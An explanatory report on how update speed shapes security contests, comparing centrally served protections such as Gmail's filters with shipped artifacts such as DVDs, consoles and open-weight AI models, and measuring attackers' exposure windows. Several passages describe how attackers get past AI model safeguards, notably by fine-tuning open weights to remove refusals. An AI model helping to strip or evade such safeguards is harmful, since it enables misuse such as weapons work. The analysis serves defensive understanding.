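# Centrally updated defences and protections shipped to attackers: how update speed decides security contests

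## Where a protection runs and who can change it

In computer security, a protection is any mechanism that keeps people from using a system in ways its defender forbids. Examples include spam filters, the encryption on film discs, and the training that makes an AI model refuse certain requests. Attackers eventually get past nearly all of them. How much that matters depends partly on how good the protection was and partly on whether the defender can still change it after the attack appears.

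Mail providers can usually change a filter for everybody at once, though they may prefer to go slowly. Gmail filters messages on Google's own computers before they reach an inbox, so users had nothing to install in 2019 when Google added filters built with TensorFlow, its machine-learning library. TechRadar reported that these filters stopped an extra 100 million spam messages a day, including messages made of images and mail from new domains that hid a little spam among legitimate traffic. Another upgrade also required no installation, but Google tried it inside the company for months and then released it gradually around the world, according to GB News' *Your Gmail inbox just got its ‘largest defence upgrade in years’*.

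Nobody could update the protection on a DVD once it had been sold. Film studios encrypted DVDs with a scheme called the Content Scramble System (CSS). DVD players had to work without a network connection, so manufacturers loaded each one in advance with every key (a string of digits that unscrambles the data) it would ever need. Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2003) report in *Self-Protecting Digital Content* that attackers easily broke the scheme's home-made cipher and that software for copying DVDs spread widely. Using a repaired scheme on new discs would have left the old discs unprotected and made every existing player obsolete.

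### Three places a protection can run

The Gmail filter is part of a served system, which runs on the defender's own machines and which others can reach only by sending requests. These requests often go through an API (application programming interface), a published address and message format that one program uses to request something from another. The attacker sees only the responses and has to guess at the rest. When the defender's engineers change the filter, the next request goes through the new version, and the attacker cannot go back to the old one unless the defender has left it running.

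This kind of central control can make up for a weak component elsewhere. Kocher and colleagues call the magnetic stripe on payment cards fundamentally insecure, but card networks kept fraud below 0.1 percent of transactions because they could manage the risk of each payment centrally and adjust the rules as fraud changed.

A protection can also run on a potential victim's machine, as browsers and antivirus programs do. Suppose somebody finds a flaw in a browser and writes an exploit, which is code or data that uses the flaw to make the program do something it should not. The browser's maker writes a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw, and sends it through an update channel, the route by which a defender delivers changes to systems already in use. The window of exposure, the time during which the attack works, ends on each machine when the patch is installed. Writing and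 delivering the patch takes time, and some people put off restarting their computers. But the exploit would harm the machine's owner, so the owner and the maker both want the flaw fixed.

The last possibility is that the protection sits on a machine or in a file that the attacker owns. A shipped artifact is a device, disc, program or file that leaves the defender's control with its protections inside it. One example is a games console, which belongs to the person its protections are meant to stop. The console runs firmware, the software that a manufacturer stores in a device to operate its hardware. Before the console starts a program, it checks a digital signature, which the manufacturer computes from the program and a secret number that only the manufacturer holds. The console verifies the signature with a matching public number, and the check fails if anyone has altered the program.

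An AI model can also be a shipped artifact. Its weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) compares them to knobs and dials in a machine. When a developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it and change the weights, including those that make it refuse requests.

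An unpatched machine is likely to be patched eventually if its owner is a potential victim, but much less likely if its owner is the attacker. Suppose a manufacturer has sold a million devices and 99 percent of them install a patch within a month. If the devices are ordinary people's computers, an attacker who could reach a million victims can now reach 10,000, and next month the number will probably be lower again. If they are consoles and the exploit lets the owner play copied games, the 10,000 that remain unpatched are largely those whose owners want the exploit. Another month or a faster update channel will not do much about these, since the owners are declining the update rather than waiting for it.

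For anything an attacker can copy, even the 99 percent may be the wrong measure, because one unpatched player that yields a decrypted film can supply everyone with an internet connection. The attacker who holds the artifact can also disconnect it, save its state before an update, restore that state if an experiment goes badly, and retry unobserved as often as he likes.

The maker of a shipped artifact still has some leverage. A console manufacturer can require new firmware for new games or online play, so owners who refuse the update lose access to them. Kocher and colleagues proposed that each film disc carry its own security code, so that new titles could correct for breaks attackers had found in older ones. They worked for a company that held patents on the idea, so their enthusiasm deserves some discount, but the mechanism is sound in principle. Both measures rely on goods the defender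 has not yet handed over, and neither can undo copies already made.

Which case applies depends on who owns the machine and what that person wants, not on the kind of product. A phone owner who fears thieves will welcome a patch to the lock, but one who wants to remove restrictions on the same phone will avoid patches. A virus writer can use an antivirus program on his own laptop to test his viruses. If a company runs an open-weight model on its own servers and sells access, the model is a served system for its customers, even though the same weights are available for download elsewhere.

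Companies between the publisher and the user, such as device makers, may also have interests of their own. DVDs carried a region code meant to stop a disc sold in one part of the world from playing in another. Kocher and colleagues report that a "secret" sequence of buttons defeated it on many players, and that some vendors appeared to have intended this. The manufacturers profited from customers who wanted to get around the code and lost nothing when they did.

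### Four powers a defender may keep

After release, a defender may keep powers other than the ability to change the protection, and may have some without others.

One advantage of running a protection centrally is being able to observe attacks. Somanchi (2017), in *New Built-In Gmail Protections to Combat Malware in Attachments*, describes how Gmail combined spam signals with information about attachments and senders to predict which messages carried malicious software that nobody had seen before. A provider can do this because many people's mail passes through one place. By contrast, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that developers of open-weight models by default see nothing of how people run them, although they may be able to arrange some monitoring with companies that specialise in hosting the models.

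The key difference between Gmail and the DVD is who can change the protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI: whoever hosts a closed model can roll out a fix to all its users, while the developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it.

Withdrawing a product is a blunter measure, and for physical goods it is incomplete because a recall depends on people sending things back. Halderman and Felten studied the copy protection that the record company Sony BMG put on music CDs, where security flaws led to a public uproar in 2005 and the recall of millions of discs. For model weights, sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a file down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a real barrier to casual misusers, though motivated ones can still find a copy that somebody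 saved or posted elsewhere. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online community of open-model users, takes up the point that open models lack an "undo button".

The defender may also be able to exclude a particular user. The operator of a served system can close an account. Disc publishers gained part of this ability with the encryption scheme they designed after CSS. According to IEEE Spectrum, if attackers extracted the keys from a player, the publishers could make those keys useless for new releases, though the player would still play old discs.

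The table shows roughly which powers hold for each product against an attacker who does not cooperate. Individual products vary.

| Protection | Observe attacks | Change the protection | Withdraw the product | Exclude a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter at a mail provider | Yes: the mail passes through the provider | Yes | Yes | Partly: senders return under new addresses |
| Antivirus program | Partly: some machines send reports | Yes, on victims' machines that accept updates | Partly: installed copies keep running | Hardly: anyone can obtain a copy |
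| Browser | Partly: crash reports and reports of malicious sites | Yes, on victims' machines that accept updates | Partly: old versions keep running | No |
| Games console | Partly: while the console is online | Partly: most firmware, but not code fixed in the chip, and the owner can refuse | Partly: the maker can end sales and online services | Partly: from online services |
| Film disc | No: publishers learn of a break from the copies in circulation | No for discs already pressed; some formats allow it for later titles | Partly: owners can ignore a recall | Partly: some formats can lock a player out of later titles |
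| Open-weight model | No, except through hosts that cooperate | No for copies already downloaded | Partly: hosting sites can remove it, but copies remain | No |
| Served model | Yes: requests reach the provider | Yes | Yes | Partly: the person may open another account |

The powers also depend on one another. A provider that can change its filter but cannot see what is getting through has to guess what to change. Exclusion does little when new identities are easy to get, which is why the entries in the last column are weak even for served systems. A spammer, for example, can register another domain in minutes. Film publishers can sometimes exclude a compromised player, but only after they have worked out from pirated copies which player it was.

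The open-weight row is the worst, and developers do not dispute this. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that determined attackers could fine-tune the two open-weight models (train them further on data the attackers choose) to get around refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. Companies that build products on the models can put safeguards around them, and OpenAI advised that some would need to, but an attacker running his own copy will not add any.

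People often want a product precisely for the powers its maker has given up, so the table is not a ranking of products from good to bad. Kapoor and colleagues list the benefits for AI models. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own hardware and keep confidential data in-house. Scientists can repeat an experiment on the same model years later, which they cannot do if a provider has retired it. More people get to decide what counts as acceptable behaviour from a model, instead of a single developer deciding for everyone. CFG's policy paper *Beyond the binary* also favours openness where developers can manage the risks, but it warns that even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety without some ability to monitor misuse and respond to it.

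### The dispute over AI safeguards

AI developers try to stop people from using their models for purposes such as writing malicious software or working on biological weapons. People disagree about whether these safeguards can last, though nobody claims they are unbreakable now. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that models had become more resistant to attack during 2025, but that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could still get past the safeguards about half the time.

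People can read that figure differently. Someone thinking of the DVD will see a safeguard that attackers have already broken and expect it to delay them briefly at best, while someone thinking of the spam filter will ask what happens the following week, after the provider has seen the attack and changed something. They disagree about how long a given attack goes on working and how much effort the next one takes. The figure can't resolve this because it measures only how often attackers succeed against a safeguard as it stood on the day of the test.

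The answer may well differ between served and open-weight models, but the two are connected. According to the same update, open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap stays small, an attacker stopped by a safeguard on a served model might still get similar help some months later from a model that no provider controls. How much harm this adds is a separate question. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse and found that most earlier studies had not established how much risk open models add beyond what closed models or a web search already make possible.

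A provider that holds all four powers may still fail to use them in time. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from October 2026, begins with a misuse of Claude, which Anthropic runs as a served model, "in ways that could support" work on biological weapons. A mail provider can tolerate some spam in the inbox while its engineers prepare the next change. How much misuse an AI developer can tolerate depends on what the attacker wanted, since closing an account does not take back an answer that somebody has already read.

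## Measuring how long attackers have before a fix takes effect

Security researchers work out how long an attack lasts by dating events in the life of a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use. For example, somebody discovers a flaw in a program that opens documents, perhaps years after the programmers introduced it. If the discoverer is an attacker, first exploitation may come next, when he emails a victim a document that takes advantage of the flaw. Disclosure makes the flaw public, often through an entry on the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) List, a catalogue that numbers each flaw. The program's maker releases a fix, which each owner may or may not install.

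A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before defenders are ready. Some researchers use the term for flaws exploited before disclosure and others for flaws exploited before the fix, so their statistics on zero-days may not be comparable.

Two models of this lifecycle date from 2000. In his essay *Full Disclosure and the Window of Exposure*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier described the danger from a flaw as a curve that rises as word of the flaw spreads, rises further once somebody writes a tool that unskilled people can run, and falls as owners install the fix. He wanted to shrink the area under the curve. In *Windows of Vulnerability*, William Arbaugh, William Fithen and John McHugh divided the life of a flaw into similar stages and applied their model to incident reports about three flaws. They found that systems often stayed vulnerable long after a fix existed. In *Large-Scale Vulnerability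 Analysis* (2006), Stefan Frei and colleagues used more than 80,000 security advisories to measure the gap between the day an exploit became available and the day a patch did.

The order of events varies from flaw to flaw. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 6*, from 2020, traced 473 flaws that entered the CVE List in 2019 and that attackers had exploited. In the most common sequence, somebody reserved a CVE number, the maker released a patch, scanning software found the flaw on a company's network, the CVE entry appeared, and attacks followed. Only 16 percent of the flaws followed this sequence, and the rest followed more than 100 others.

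### Counting exposed days

Once the events have dates, one can count how many days of exposure a flaw causes. Let N be the number of systems with the flaw and H the horizon, the number of days over which to count, starting from the first attack. The defender takes D days to detect the attack and another F days to release a fix. A share u of the systems never installs it, and the others install it after m days on average. Exposure, in system-days, is

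N × [(D + F) + (1 − u)·m + u·(H − D − F)]

Every system is vulnerable for the first D + F days. After that, systems that eventually install the fix stay vulnerable for another m days on average, and those that never install it stay vulnerable until the horizon. The formula assumes that m is much shorter than the time remaining after the fix. Otherwise some owners would install the fix after the horizon, and m would include those extra days.

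The table works out four cases per system over 365 days. All the input values are invented for illustration.

| Case | D + F | m | u | Days before the fix | Days waiting to install | Days from systems never updated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server run by the defender | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Browser | 3 | 5 | 2% | 3 | 4.9 | 7.2 | about 15 |
| Device fleet | 30 | 30 | 20% | 30 | 24 | 67 | 121 |
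| Copy the attacker never updates | 3 | – | 100% | 3 | 0 | 362 | 365 |

On the server, all the exposure comes before the fix, so only faster detection or faster engineering can reduce it. In the browser case, the 2 percent of users who never update add more to the average exposure than the other 98 percent do while they wait to install. Devices that never update account for over half of the fleet's total exposure.

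With its terms collected, the formula for each system is (1 − u)·(D + F + m) + u·H, and speed affects only the first part. If the fleet's maker halved D, F and m, exposure would drop from 121 days to 97. Halving only the share of devices that never update would reduce it to about 91 days. The first part is zero for the attacker's own copy, so he has 365 days however quickly the defender writes the fix.

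The formula gives every exposed day the same weight, although attackers may ignore a flaw for months and then exploit it widely. It also assumes that the attack came before the fix. If attackers learn of the flaw only by comparing the software before and after a patch (patch diffing), the first term no longer applies, and the count includes only machines still unpatched when the attack begins. A defender who faces a series of attacks, as film publishers did when they blacklisted one extracted player key after another, needs a separate count for each round.

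### How long attacks go unnoticed

D is the hardest of these quantities to measure, because nobody records when an unnoticed attack starts. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitras, both at the antivirus company Symantec, worked backwards from attacks that had since been discovered. Symantec had records from 11 million computers whose owners had agreed to share data. As *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) describes, the researchers took malicious files that Symantec's antivirus program could by then identify as exploiting known flaws, and searched older records of files on customers' machines to see when the same files had first appeared.

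"Before We Knew It" identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure, and eWeek gives the range as 19 days to 30 months. Earlier studies often relied on the date when somebody published a demonstration exploit, which may be long after real attacks began.

The 312-day average is uncertain because it comes from only 18 flaws. It also covers only flaws that attackers used before disclosure, so it is not the head start they get on a typical flaw. But the sample would miss any attack that no antivirus company ever recognised, and some of those may have run for longer.

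Still, a value of D near 312 days changes the comparison between served systems and everything else. With D at 312 days and one day to write the fix, the formula gives the server an exposure of 313 days, up from 3. An operator who can change every copy of a program in a minute gains very little from that speed if he learns of the attack after ten months.

The ten-month figure doesn't measure how much harm attackers do in that time. The Register (2012) quotes the researchers' finding that the volume of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000 after disclosure. People who hold a secret exploit have reason to use it sparingly, since every use risks revealing it. The period before disclosure may be long and very bad for a few chosen victims, while most people encounter the attack only later, when a patch may already exist.

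### From disclosure to an installed fix

Makers of operating systems usually have a fix ready by the time a flaw becomes public. Lidestri and Rowe (2022), in *Quantifying the Milestones of Cyber Vulnerabilities*, collected 10,912 operating-system flaws and found patch dates for 8,860 of them. The median patch came out one day before disclosure. Researchers often report a flaw privately and hold back the details while the maker works on a patch, so the time from disclosure to patch can understate how long the maker took.

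To better gauge how quickly makers react when a flaw takes them by surprise, Lidestri and Rowe looked at the 3,161 flaws whose patch came after disclosure. The median delay was 18 days, but some patches took so long that the mean was 57. A Weibull distribution with a shape parameter of 0.70 fitted these delays best. A value below 1 means that the chance of a patch arriving on any given day falls as time passes, so a flaw that has gone unpatched for three months will probably stay unpatched for a good while longer. If anything, these figures understate the delays, because Lidestri and Rowe kept only the earliest date when a flaw needed several patches for different products.

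Installing a fix takes even longer. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute studied Kenna's repair data from hundreds of organisations and found that the organisations took about a month to fix half of their vulnerable machines and about five months to fix 80 percent.

Suppose the unpatched share of machines falls in a straight line from 100 to 50 percent in the first 30 days after a patch comes out, then to 20 percent by day 150, and stays there for the rest of the year. The average machine is then exposed for about 108 days that year: 23 in the first month, 42 in the next four months and 43 in the remainder. The total is probably too high, since patching tends to go fastest at the start and organisations will patch some of the last fifth before the year ends. But even a large error would leave most of the exposure after the first month, the patching deadline many companies set themselves.

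Attackers began before that deadline, using 10.8 percent of the 473 flaws before a patch existed and 44.2 percent by the end of the first month after its release. The danger to most companies was smaller than that sounds, because three-quarters of the flaws triggered detections at fewer than one organisation in 11,000. Even when attacks on a flaw spread, they took about two and a half months to reach half of the organisations that eventually saw them. These numbers come from network sensors, which also record attempts against software the organisation doesn't run, so they overstate how often an attack could have succeeded.

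The study also compared flaws according to whether somebody had published exploit code before the patch. When exploit code came first, sensors detected attacks 47 days earlier on average. Publication may have helped attackers, but it may also have helped security companies write rules to detect attacks that were already under way. Kenna and Cyentia left the question open. Organisations patched these flaws no faster, which counts against the argument that early publication spurs defenders to act. Kenna commissioned the study and sells software for prioritising patches, so it had an interest in the result, though the study's caveats are unusually frank.

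On personal computers, even deciding when a machine has been fixed can be tricky. According to a summary by one of the researchers that Schneier quotes in *Research on Patch Deployment*, *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) covers 1,593 flaws in ten Windows programs, such as browsers and document readers, across 8.4 million computers. The same flaw could exist in several places on one computer. For example, one flaw in Adobe's Flash Player was also in Adobe Reader, which had its own component for playing Flash files, so replacing Flash Player left the flaw in Reader.

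In the exposure formula, m should therefore run until the owner has patched the last copy on a machine, and u should include every machine with even one unpatched copy. If every machine has two copies of a flaw, and owners never patch 10 percent of each (an invented figure), then 19 percent of machines stay vulnerable, assuming that patching one copy is independent of patching the other. A maker who looks only at its own program would report 10 percent. Dumitraș (2015), who worked on the study, also points out that an updater has to shorten the window of exposure without breaking other software that depends on the program.

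### When the average time to exploit is negative

The most widely quoted figure for the attacker's head start comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins. Its "time to exploit" is the average number of days from the release of a patch to the first known exploitation of the flaw, and it is negative when exploitation came first. Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws* reports averages of 63 days for 2018 and 2019, 44 days for 2020 and early 2021, and 32 days for 2021 and 2022. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports five days for 2023, and its *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports −1 day for 2024. Kutscher (2026) gives an estimate of −7 days for 2025 in *M-Trends 2026* and takes this to mean that exploitation now routinely begins before a patch exists.

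That may well be true, but a negative average can't establish it. Suppose attackers first exploit nine flaws 20 days after the patch and a tenth 250 days before it. The average is −7 days, even though the patch came first for nine of the ten flaws. The reverse happened in 2023. Mandiant examined 138 exploited flaws from that year and found that attackers had used 97 of them (70 percent) before a patch existed, yet the average was five days after the patch. The share of zero-days is better evidence for Kutscher's claim than the average is.

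A median is less sensitive than a mean to a few extreme cases. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives both for a different interval, the time until the US cybersecurity agency CISA adds a flaw to its list of those known to be exploited. In 2025 the median was 5 days and the mean was 28.5 days.

The choice of flaws matters as much as the choice of average. Time to exploit covers only flaws that attackers were caught using. Kenna and Cyentia found evidence of exploitation for 473 of the more than 18,000 flaws on the CVE List for 2019, so the average leaves out the great majority, which attackers may never use. Mandiant's data is also skewed towards serious intrusions. *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) bases its metrics on the firm's own investigations of targeted attacks, and organisations call in investigators only for unusual break-ins. This probably explains much of the gap between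 the 70 percent of zero-days in Mandiant's 2023 sample and the 11 percent that Kenna and Cyentia found for 2019 flaws using a broad network of sensors. The two figures therefore don't show that the share of zero-days rose that much in four years.

CPO Magazine's *Mandiant: 70% of Exploited Vulnerabilities in 2023 Were Zero-Days* also notes that Mandiant had to estimate some of the dates, because victims often don't disclose when exploitation began or give only the month or quarter. If investigators miss the earliest attacks, the true average is lower than the published one. But investigators have also become better at detecting zero-days, which would push the average down from year to year even if attackers behaved as before. The published figures may therefore understate how early attackers start and exaggerate how much faster they have become. The estimate for the latest year also can't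 include flaws that attackers will first exploit a year or more after the patch, which would raise the average.

Some of the decline does look real. The average fell from 44 days in Mandiant's sample for 2020 to early 2021 to 32 days in its sample for 2021 to 2022. A shift towards zero-days can't account for that drop, because their proportion was almost the same in both samples (61 and 62 percent).

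Installing patches faster does not stop attacks that happen before the patch exists. In the formula, m starts only after D + F days, so a company that cut m from a month to an hour would be just as exposed during those days. Shortening D or F would help, as would measures that don't depend on knowing the flaw, such as keeping a server off the public internet.

Patching can still help after a flaw has been a zero-day, because time to exploit covers only the first attacker. Help Net Security reports that in 2025 at least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server before the patch, and three more used it afterwards. A company that patched on the first day could still have kept out the later three. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) found the same pattern on a larger scale. *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities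 Were Zero-Days* (Schneier, 2024) quotes the agencies as saying that most of the flaws attackers used most often in 2023 had started as zero-days. The agencies add that attackers still have the most success within two years after disclosure, and that a flaw becomes less useful to them as more owners patch.

A patch also does not remove attackers who broke in before it was installed. Some groups use a flaw in a router or similar network device to plant a backdoor, a hidden program that lets them return. Mandiant found that intrusions with one such backdoor, BRICKSTORM, went unnoticed for 393 days on average. Network devices usually can't run the monitoring software companies use on laptops and servers, and Kutscher reports that the backdoor routinely survives reboots and standard clean-up work.

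## Spam filtering and antivirus updates

A mail provider is exposed to a new kind of spam only until it notices the spam and changes the filter. Gmail's engineers spent years shortening that time. *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* (Hearn, 2014) describes how they did it, drawing on Hearn's four and a half or so years on the team that dealt with abuse of Gmail.

### How reports change the filter

Gmail's filter gave each sending domain a reputation score from 0 to 100, which estimated the percentage of its mail that was legitimate. The score was based on users' "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" clicks and on the filter's own verdicts. The clicks counted for much more, so users could correct the filter when it was wrong. Leaving a message in the inbox without complaint also counted in the sender's favour.

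The score was a moving average, in which new messages gradually displace old ones. In a simple version with invented numbers, each message moves the score one percent of the way towards 100 if it is legitimate, or towards 0 if it is spam. A domain that scored 90 and then sent only spam would fall to 33 after 100 messages and below 5 after 300. A large provider may receive 300 messages from one domain within seconds, while a small one may take months to receive that many.

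Google later gave reputations to other features of a message, such as its links. Spammers can keep rewording an advert, but the link still has to lead to their shop. Reputations also spread between features. If a link with a bad score appeared in mail from an unknown address, the address got a bad score too, and so did other links sent from it. A spammer who changed every feature but one could therefore lose all the new domains and addresses he had just bought.

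The first version of Gmail's system for scoring senders recalculated scores in batches, which took hours. Gmail had to deliver mail from unknown senders to learn whether they were spammers, so spammers had a reason to use new domains and finish sending before the scores were updated. Google eventually built a system that recalculated scores as mail arrived and applied the new score to every later message to any user. Hearn thought even a three-minute delay would be too long.

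User reports are messy evidence of which messages are spam. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explain in *The War Against Spam* that Google also used labelled messages to train classification rules, but that many users rarely or never labelled anything. If fewer than half the recipients of a new spam message report it, and engineers treat all unreported mail as legitimate, most copies of the spam enter the training data as examples of good mail. Google used various rules of thumb to choose training messages that avoided this problem.

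### What spammers can still find out

Because the filter stays on Google's computers, spammers cannot keep an old version or test thousands of wordings against it on their own machines. But they can open Gmail accounts and send themselves drafts to see which ones reach the inbox. Taylor and colleagues say that spammers did this regularly. Google therefore did not sort the spam folder by how suspicious each message looked, since spammers could have used the order to see which drafts came closest to getting through. Each test shows only how the filter behaved at that moment, and it gives Google another sample of the spammer's work.

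In *Abuse at scale*, a 2012 talk, Hearn recalls that spam made up over half of Gmail's outgoing mail within months of the service opening to everyone in 2006. Spammers also used their accounts to mark their own mail as "not spam". Google could not just charge for accounts, because the reputation system needed reports from many ordinary users. Instead, it tried to make accounts expensive to obtain in bulk, for example by asking users who looked suspicious to verify a phone number. According to Hearn, the black-market price rose from about $25 per thousand accounts to about $100. Raising it further was hard because at a higher price spammers could profitably buy SIM cards and verify the numbers.

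Spammers also got around filters by putting their pages on popular blogging sites or hiding their links behind link-shortening services, because a filter could not block those domains without also blocking a lot of legitimate mail. They still do something similar. Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory*, from June 2026, describes phishing pages hidden in cloud documents and malicious software distributed through Google Sites, Google's web-hosting service.

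### From signature files to cloud lookup

Early antivirus programs recognised malicious files by signatures, which are patterns or fingerprints taken from files the antivirus company had already examined. The company had to obtain a sample, write and test a signature, then publish it in a file that customers' computers downloaded on a schedule. If a computer checks once a day at a random time, it waits 12 hours on average after the signature comes out. Hourly checks cut the average wait to half an hour, but they don't shorten the time before publication.

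Cloud lookup lets a computer check a file with the company's server as soon as it encounters the file. In 2017 Microsoft described how its antivirus program first tried to judge a file using models on the computer. In relatively rare cases, it sent metadata, a short description of the file, to a server that could reply within milliseconds. If this isn't enough, according to Packt's *Block at first sight*, the program locks the file for up to a minute and uploads a copy for closer analysis. If the server finds the file malicious in that time, the program never lets it run. Microsoft's *Configure cloud block timeout period* gives a default limit of ten seconds, which administrators can extend.

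| Step | Delay it removed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent signature files | Part of the wait for the next download | Finding a sample, then writing and testing a signature |
| Looking up a known file on a server | The rest of the wait for a download | The time until the company has judged that file |
| Automatic analysis on the server | Most of the wait for a human analyst | Files that the analysis cannot settle |
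| Holding the file during the analysis | The attacker's head start on the first computer | Files still undecided when the hold ends, and computers that are offline |

In a demonstration reported by Winhelponline, Microsoft's server received a file at 19:48:59 and classified it as malicious at 19:49:01. Microsoft could then block the file on every computer with cloud protection. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes an earlier case in which a server classifier took only seconds to block a new variant of Spora, a program that encrypts people's files for ransom. Microsoft chose both examples to show its product at its best, and they show how quickly it can classify a file but not how often it does so correctly.

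Cloud lookup also makes it harder for a virus writer to test his work on his own laptop. He can disconnect the laptop and test against the models stored on it, but he can't learn the server's verdict without sending Microsoft a description of his file, and perhaps the file itself.

An attacker may not need to know the antivirus program's verdict on his malware if he alters it for each victim. Changing a single byte gives a file a new fingerprint, so a server that looks up the fingerprint finds no match. Sending a verdict on one victim's file to millions of other computers then protects none of them, because they will never receive that file. The antivirus program has to recognise something the copies share, such as how they behave when run. Collecting more copies can help Microsoft train a better classifier, but however quickly the company delivers it, the classifier has to work on files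 that were not in its training data.

### Timing phishing victims against blocklists

Phishers can do with web addresses what virus writers do with files. Browsers check each address against a blocklist as one protection against phishing sites, which are fake pages that ask for passwords or payment details. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how many victims reached such pages before browsers began to warn about them.

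The researchers worked with a large financial company that phishers often impersonated. Many of the fake pages loaded images from the company's real website or sent victims there afterwards, so the company's logs recorded the visits. They matched a year of these logs, from October 2018 to September 2019, with lists of known phishing addresses. After removing visits by automated scanners, they compared the time of each visit with the time the address first appeared on a list.

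On average, the first victim arrived 8 hours and 44 minutes before the listing, and the last 12 hours and 26 minutes after it. The researchers included in this timeline only people whose accounts later showed fraud or access by an attacker, and over 60 percent of them had visited before the listing. Even if every browser had shown a warning at the moment of detection, it would have come too late for them.

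The warnings took longer to have an effect. An hour after detection, phishing was still about 72 percent as effective as before against people whose browsers had built-in warnings. This fell to 44 percent after two hours, and below 10 percent only after about seven. Delivering the warnings faster would have saved some of the later victims, but finding the pages sooner would have saved more people.

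Victims' reports came too late to do this. The first report reached the company an average of 9.62 hours after the first email in a campaign. A mail provider may get reports sooner, because clicking a button in Gmail is easier than forwarding an email to a bank.

A few campaigns were also far more successful than average. The largest 10 percent of attacks drew 89 percent of the visits that the company could trace to its customers, and the largest lasted 259 days on a single hacked domain. Eight of the 20 largest gave each visitor a separate web address that did not work for anyone else. Oest and colleagues reported addresses by hand, but by the time these were on the blocklists, the attackers had moved their pages to new ones.

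These data cover only one company's customers and only phishing sites that contacted its website. The researchers estimate that they could observe about 39 percent of the known sites impersonating the company. Sites that kept every image on the attackers' own servers might have lasted longer or shorter than those observed. Browser protections may also have improved since 2019.

Blocklists differ a great deal in speed. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that the list kept by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, had a median detection time of 42.4 days. The count apparently starts when somebody registers the domain, which may be long before a phisher uses it, and this could explain the difference from the nine hours in the earlier study. The gap between lists is more informative. Another list, Phishing.Database, added domains a median of 64.4 days after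 the industry body had, so its users could remain exposed to sites that other defenders already knew about.

Sharing reports can help even without a better detector. *PhishLang* (2024) checked phishing addresses against Google's and Microsoft's browser protections and two public blocklists, then reported the ones they had missed. Detection rates rose considerably over the following week, especially for pages designed to evade scanners.

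Another approach is to predict the rest of a campaign from one address. The system described in *PhishLumos* (2025) does this, and it produced blocking rules a median of 192.8 hours before analysts at JPCERT/CC, Japan's computer emergency team, verified the addresses. The researchers tested their own system and compared it with human verification, which probably comes later than the fastest automatic blocking.

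Defenders can still prevent fraud after a victim has visited a phishing page. In the study by Oest and colleagues, fraudulent transactions came an average of 5.19 days after the visit, which often gave the company time to secure the account. Mail providers can also remove phishing emails they have already delivered, which helps because victims kept clicking links in old messages after spam filters had begun blocking new ones. Microsoft's zero-hour auto purge removes such emails, though Augmentt says it searches only the last 48 hours of mail.

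In a March 2026 benchmark, Microsoft credited the purge with removing 70.8 percent of the malicious messages that had reached inboxes, and other companies' products with removing 29.2 percent. These figures add up to exactly 100 percent, so they are probably shares of the messages that at least one product removed, which would exclude any message that every product missed.

### What the companies' figures count

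Google's figures for Gmail have a similar problem. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* claims that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute and more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware. If both figures were exact, about 14 million unwanted messages a day would still get through. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, puts Gmail's users at more than 2.5 billion, so the average user would receive one such message about every six months. That rate seems too low, probably because Google can count only the spam that it or its users have recognised. ITPro's older report, *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*, gives the figure more narrowly, as a share of the phishing attempts that Google detects.

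Wen, a senior director at Google, also says that a new language model blocks 20 percent more spam and reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. Google already claimed to block 99.9 percent of spam in the older report. Blocking the remaining 0.1 percent could hardly add 20 percent, so the figure probably refers to something narrower than all spam. Wen also says that users reported 35 percent fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. This may be the most useful of Wen's figures because it depends on what people found in their inboxes.

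Microsoft reports activity on a similar scale in *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), where it says it screens 5 billion emails a day and blocks about 4.5 million new malware attempts. These figures measure how much Microsoft observes, not how much it misses or how long a successful attack keeps working.

### Why filters cannot simply be stricter

Gmail could stop most new phishing by refusing mail from unfamiliar senders, but it would also refuse a first message from a new employer or a hospital. Even narrow rules can block legitimate mail. Hearn recalls that Gmail once accidentally discarded mail for a woman named Olivia Gradina because her name contains "viagra" if the space is ignored.

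At Gmail's scale, even a small error rate affects many messages. ITPro reported that 50 to 70 percent of the messages Gmail received were spam. If half were spam, 10 million spam emails a minute would mean about 10 million legitimate ones, and a filter that was wrong about one in a thousand of those would hide 10,000 a minute. Taylor and colleagues add that many users hardly ever look in their spam folders. The provider therefore hears less about legitimate mail marked as spam than about spam that reaches the inbox.

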